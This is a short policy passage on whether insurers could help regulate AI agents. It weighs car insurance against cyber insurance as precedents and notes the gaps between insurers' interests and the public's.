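The hope behind Harbor's plan is that insurers will do some of a regulator's work. An insurer that has to pay for an agent's mistakes has a reason to find out what causes them, and it can refuse cover or charge more if an owner won't fix a problem. It can also change its requirements faster than a legislature can. Weil and colleagues cite car insurers, which commonly offer discounts and advice to encourage safer driving. An agent's insurer could require spending limits and separate backups, which are easy to verify. It would also see claims from many owners that no single owner would know about.

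Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. For years, insurers sold it based on short questionnaires, and many tightened their requirements only after ransomware attacks caused large losses. Kenneally warned in 2025 that they could do the same with AI. According to Hinton, standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents, so an insurer could not simply reuse its existing checklist. An insurer that demands expensive precautions may also lose customers to one that demands less, at least until customers start making claims.

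An insurer's interests also differ from the public's. If a policy pays at most $1 million, the insurer has no financial reason to prevent losses beyond that amount. Nor does it have one to prevent harm that victims cannot trace or prove, because nobody will claim for it. It might prefer its customers to keep fewer records. Lawmakers who want insurers to police AI agents would therefore have to require high coverage limits and good records, and make the agents traceable enough for victims to bring claims.
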